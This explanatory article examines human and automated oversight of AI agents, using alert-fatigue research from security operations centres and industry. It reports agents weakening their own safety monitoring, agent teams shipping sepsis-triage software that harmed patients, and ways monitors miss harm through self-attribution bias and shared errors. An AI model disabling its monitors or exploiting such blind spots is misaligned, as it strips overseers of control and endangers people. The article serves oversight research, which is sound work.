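If the four rates were 95%, 90%, 90% and 80% (made-up values), people would escalate 62% of harmful cases. A company that published only the 90% flagging rate would make its oversight look much more effective.

Published figures on AI monitors have had gaps. In early 2026, Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged simulated attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks passed the later filters and reached a human reviewer. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every case that employees had independently flagged. Employees tend to notice the obvious cases, so a monitor could flag everything they flag and still miss subtle ones.

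OpenAI now also tests its system on simulated attacks, has people try to defeat it, and audits current internal traffic. An audit can find misses that nobody has reported, but it takes a lot of reading. In the example with a million actions, about 996,000 pass the two filters, and 17 of those are harmful, or one in 58,600. At ten seconds per action, an auditor picking actions at random would read for about 163 hours to find one. Simulated attacks take much less reading, because the company knows where they are. Like the test images at airport checkpoints, they can also be used to measure how well the human reviewers perform, provided the attacks resemble what a real agent would do.

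### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text gives water pressure monitoring systems as an example of such a component, so Article 14 may cover some of the industrial detectors described earlier. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention oil pipelines, and it usually wouldn't include a general coding agent.

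The article does not yet apply. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys.

Providers will have to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and the oversight measures must match the risk. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. There must also be a stop button or a similar way to halt the system safely. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority they need.

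Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. This is a modest requirement, which a provider could try to meet with a paragraph in the manual. The article doesn't limit how many cases an overseer may have to judge in an hour or set a minimum for how many errors they should catch.

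Anthropic's testers had much of what the article describes, since they could read every command before it ran and refuse any of them. They still approved 86% of the dangerous commands. To learn whether oversight works in practice, a regulator would need a similar test, with planted errors and the real overseers at their normal workload.

The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

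## Which industrial findings carry over to AI oversight, and which do not

An industrial finding should hold for AI oversight if its cause is present there too. When faults are rare, most alerts are false. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds in any field. Findings about people may carry over where the work is similar. But an AI agent, unlike a pipeline, can react to the software that monitors it, so findings that assume otherwise may not carry over.

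Because few studies have followed people who review flags from AI monitors, much of the evidence has to come from an older job, reviewing alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. The teams that do this, called security operations centres (SOCs), are the closest existing case because their analysts get more alerts than they can read and the attackers try not to trigger any.

### Alerts in security operations centres

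In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts that network software raised at an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine security staff faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Reading 24,000 alerts at ten seconds each would take 67 hours, so the staff could not have read them all. From 2020, a router handled some alerts automatically, for example by blocking the sender.

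About one alert in 10,000 was connected with a successful attack. Finding attacks is easier than that rate suggests, because alerts come in clusters. One attack in November 2021 set off about 1,100 alerts, nearly all for repeated login attempts, and an analyst who took any one of them seriously could have found the attack. An AI agent may also trigger several flags in one session, so a company should measure what share of incidents its overseers find, as well as how many flags they judge correctly.

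Most of the other alerts were not software errors. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were "benign triggers", which correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated program the organisation has chosen to keep. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), 21 interviewees from seven SOCs attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. The same problem arises in AI monitoring when an agent deletes a folder because the user asked it to. Better information about what is normal or permitted helps more here than a more sensitive detector. Better rules also help. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) reports that rules that did not limit repeated alerts or separate successful attacks from failed ones caused analysts significantly more work, and that a SOC could reduce this work without losing coverage.

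False alarms take up time, but it is less clear that they worsen analysts' judgement. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 people, mostly students and IT staff, each judged 50 simulated alarms about suspicious logins. Half of the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other.

| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
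| True alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were true | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall from 80% to 33%, which the paper treats as a loss of accuracy, would have happened even if the second group had judged each alarm exactly as well as the first. Only about 39% of its escalated alarms would then have been true, because it had more false alarms to escalate by mistake. The extra time is a real drawback. The experiment lasted under an hour and gave the second group only seven true alarms, so it can't rule out that analysts miss more attacks after months of this work.

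Security analysts don't read every alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes analysts who suppress whole classes of alert or skim by severity, which leaves gaps that a skilled attacker can use. A 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, cited in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), found that teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not act on 67% of them. Vectra sells products meant to solve this problem, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

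### False alerts and silent monitors

The finding that most alerts are false when harms are rare carries over with the least doubt, as the earlier example of a million agent actions a day showed. But the base rate can change faster for AI agents than for steel pipes, which corrode over years, because a developer can replace the model behind every agent overnight. A threshold that suited the old model may flag too many or too few of the new one's actions, and the company may not know which until reviewers have checked a sample.

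People will probably also check less when a monitor is usually right. In the flight simulations, complacency appeared when people had other work to do, and developers use agents largely so that they can do other work. The decline among Anthropic's testers also suggests this, although they were approving commands one by one without relying on a monitor. To test this, researchers would have to give some people a monitor that rarely misses problems and others one that often does, then compare how many of the misses each group finds.

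In at least one case, no monitor reported the harm. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents made about 15,000 edits to a German wiki, and two outside researchers found the edits by searching the internet, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. At the supercomputing centre, the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues examined. Both cases support keeping some searches that don't start from an alert.

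### Alerts that nobody owns

Countries with a named contact answered methane alerts far more often than countries without one. In 2013, the American retailer Target's new $1.6 million malware detector correctly raised an alarm about software that was stealing customers' card details. Analysts at a security operations center in Bangalore escalated the alarm to a second center in Minneapolis, which took no action, according to Alahmadi and colleagues. So an alert can reach the right department without anyone there being required to answer it by a deadline.

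Teams of AI agents have a similar problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The instructions set goals of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both.

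The teams' software caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 35 or 36 points for the next two, and about 1 and 5 points for the others. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from how a team did on another task. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found the general pattern across 12 tasks.

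In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it harmed patients, or to try to fix it once they had discovered the harm. Single agents had an average advantage of 24 points across all the models, but this shrank to 4 points when the researchers compared runs that were alike in these three behaviours. They call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent kept to its own part even when it saw a problem elsewhere. The analysis is only suggestive, because another AI model labelled the behaviours and the researchers did not vary them directly. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

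The remedies are more informative for anyone who designs an escalation process.

| Change to the team in the sepsis task | Result |
|---|---|
| Every coder is responsible for the whole system's safety | Did not close the gap |
| Coders must escalate safety concerns to the manager | Did not close the gap |
| Agents review each other's work | Did not close the gap |
| All agents share a group chat | Helped partly with two models |
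| One coder is safety lead and may change any file | Worked with three of five models, uneven with two |
| A safety lead, plus a written safety specification from the manager | Worked reliably |

Making everyone responsible did not work, and neither did escalating to a manager with other duties. The lead had a specific duty and the power to fix what was wrong, which the second SOC at Target also had but did not use. The experiment involved AI agents building software, all of them Claude models, rather than people answering alerts. It supports naming an owner, but it had no deadlines, so the case for those still rests on industrial practice and common sense.

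### Pausing first

Stopping a pipeline by default when an alarm sounds protects better than waiting for people to agree, but needless stops can make this too expensive. Pausing an AI agent is usually much cheaper. If pausing for a quick look costs $5 and 2% of flags are correct, pausing at every flag costs $250 for each harmful action caught. In the earlier pipeline example, stopping at every leak alarm cost about $5 million for each real leak. Stopping by default should therefore be worthwhile in more cases for AI agents than for pipelines, including for fairly minor harms.

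The monitor described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alert was false. Resuming needs care, because a user who has seen dozens of false alerts could do it as readily as the San Pedro Bay crew restarted its pump.

A pause also works only if it comes in time. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that an action may already be complete by the time the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. For some requests, the system only sends an alert and does not stop them automatically. An agent's edits to a project folder are easy to reverse, but nobody can make a published password secret again. The guide recommends human approval for consequential actions. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands in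 a long stream of prompts, so approval is more likely to work if a company reserves it for the few actions that can't be undone.

### Agents that react to being watched

A measured detection rate for cracks should hold until the inspection tool or the pipe changes, because cracks do not react to being inspected. An AI agent's behaviour, however, may depend on the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). This appears to be a recent change, because *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases from the first half of 2026, includes none in which agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence.

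This matters even if the agent does not intend to escape oversight. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. A monitor that raises no alerts could mean that nothing is wrong or that the monitor has stopped working. A company could pause its agents whenever monitoring stops, but people might start to explain away frequent interruptions, as happened at San Pedro Bay.

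Detection rates also go out of date sooner in AI oversight. SOCs have long faced opponents who adapt, yet Ndichu and colleagues found gaps in how researchers test alert-screening software against deliberate evasion. A miss rate measured on last year's agents, or on staged cases in which the agent did not try to avoid notice, is a weak basis for deciding how many people to employ this year.

### Harm that stays in dispute

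At San Pedro Bay, oil on the water confirmed the leak. When an AI agent restarts a server after a vague instruction, there may be no comparable evidence to settle whether the user authorised it. Two careful reviewers can read the complete record and still disagree. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, notes that overseers interpret warning signs according to their prior beliefs, their experience and the downsides they expect from errors and interventions.

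Even where there is a right answer, people may not be able to say why it is right. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases based on alarms from their own workplace. The analysts correctly judged 83% of the cases as true or false alarms, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain a case well. This is one small study, but it suggests a problem for AI oversight, where a reviewer may have to convince a developer or the user that an action was harmful.

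A company also can't calculate the share of flags that are correct if its reviewers disagree about which ones are. It could have two reviewers judge the same sample of flags separately and publish how often they agree, which would at least show how much readers can trust its error rates.

### More work than people can do

A pipeline company gets more alerts when it builds another line or adds sensors. A company that uses AI agents can multiply them by buying more computing power, faster than it can train reviewers. For example, if agents' actions double every six months and the number of reviewers grows by 20% a year, each reviewer will have about 11 times as many flags after two years. To keep each reviewer's workload constant, the company would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 0.4% to less than 0.04%, or leave most flags unread.

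Some of the work is easier in AI oversight than in industry, however. A company with complete records of an agent's work can run a new monitor on an old incident, or show the incident to reviewers who don't know how it ended, whereas a pipeline company can't repeat a leak to see whether another controller would have stopped the pipeline sooner. OpenAI paused access to a long-running model after failures that its existing tests had not captured, and used those failures to build new tests before restoring limited access. Companies can also insert as many test cases as they like into reviewers' queues without risking equipment.

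Testing monitors on stored cases can still make them look more reliable than they are in use. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models were more likely to overlook a risky action if it appeared in the conversation as their own earlier work than if a user presented it in a new conversation. Merely telling a model that it had produced the action did not cause the bias. Developers often test monitors on fixed examples, which leave this bias out. A simple precaution is to have the monitor judge each action in a fresh conversation.

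### Should AI reviewers replace people?

If people get tired and the work keeps growing, it seems sensible to let AI do the reviewing. Anthropic's classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than its human testers did. Roelofs (2024) reports on a security system at a company with over 50,000 employees that combined weak signals from many alerts. It detected all 592 attacks with two false positives, so a person reviewing its output would have had almost nothing to correct.

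These results strongly support having machines do the first triage, but they are weaker evidence for removing people altogether. The 592 attacks can include only those that somebody had identified, and Ndichu and colleagues found that few of the 87 main studies in their survey had tested a system in live operation.

The main objection is that two AI models may make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 openly available models judge whether simple claims were true. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false. The paper gives a formula for how often two checkers fail together. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as their error rates and *ρ* as the correlation between their errors,

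shared errors = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap that occurs because the same cases are hard for both checkers. The next table applies the formula to a hypothetical second monitor paired with one that misses 17% of harmful actions, the same rate as Claude Code's two filters. The correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured using classifiers that read the models' internal activity.

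| Second monitor | Its own misses | Correlation | Harmful actions that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 10% | 0 | 1.7% |
| From another model family | 10% | 0.26 | 4.6% |
| From the same family | 10% | 0.36 | 5.8% |
| From the same family, but more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 3.8% |

A company that assumed its two monitors err independently would expect about a third of the real number of shared misses. Buying the second monitor from another developer helps a little, but less than choosing a more accurate one, and the measured benefit was inconsistent. With one type of classifier, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim in 9.8% of cases when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. These results come from judging simple claims, which is different from monitoring agents,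 and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has written.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the truth. If two models each accept both "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", they must share a mistake. But this check can't detect a shared mistake if both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

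Anthropic's study of testers suggested that a human reviewer is not fully independent either. But a person can call the user or notice that a project makes no sense, and a second model reading the same record lacks those sources of evidence. This difference in evidence probably matters more than whether the second checker is human.

The other objection is that people will lose the skill to judge hard cases if machines handle all the easy ones. The colonoscopy studies give only weak support for a rapid loss, and good triage could help people keep the skill. In the earlier example, a third filter raised the share of harmful cases in the reviewers' queue from 2% to 48%, so reviewers would see far more harmful cases per hour. But they would lose familiarity with ordinary activity, which they need to recognise a benign trigger. A company could counter this by adding a random sample of unflagged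 actions to the queue, which would also help check whether the filters miss harmful cases.

How the machine presents a case may matter as much as who decides. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* describes a long-running study of language models in a working security operations center. Analysts used the models to gather context and make sense of alerts, not to make the final decision. The study recommended that software show analysts evidence instead of recommendations.
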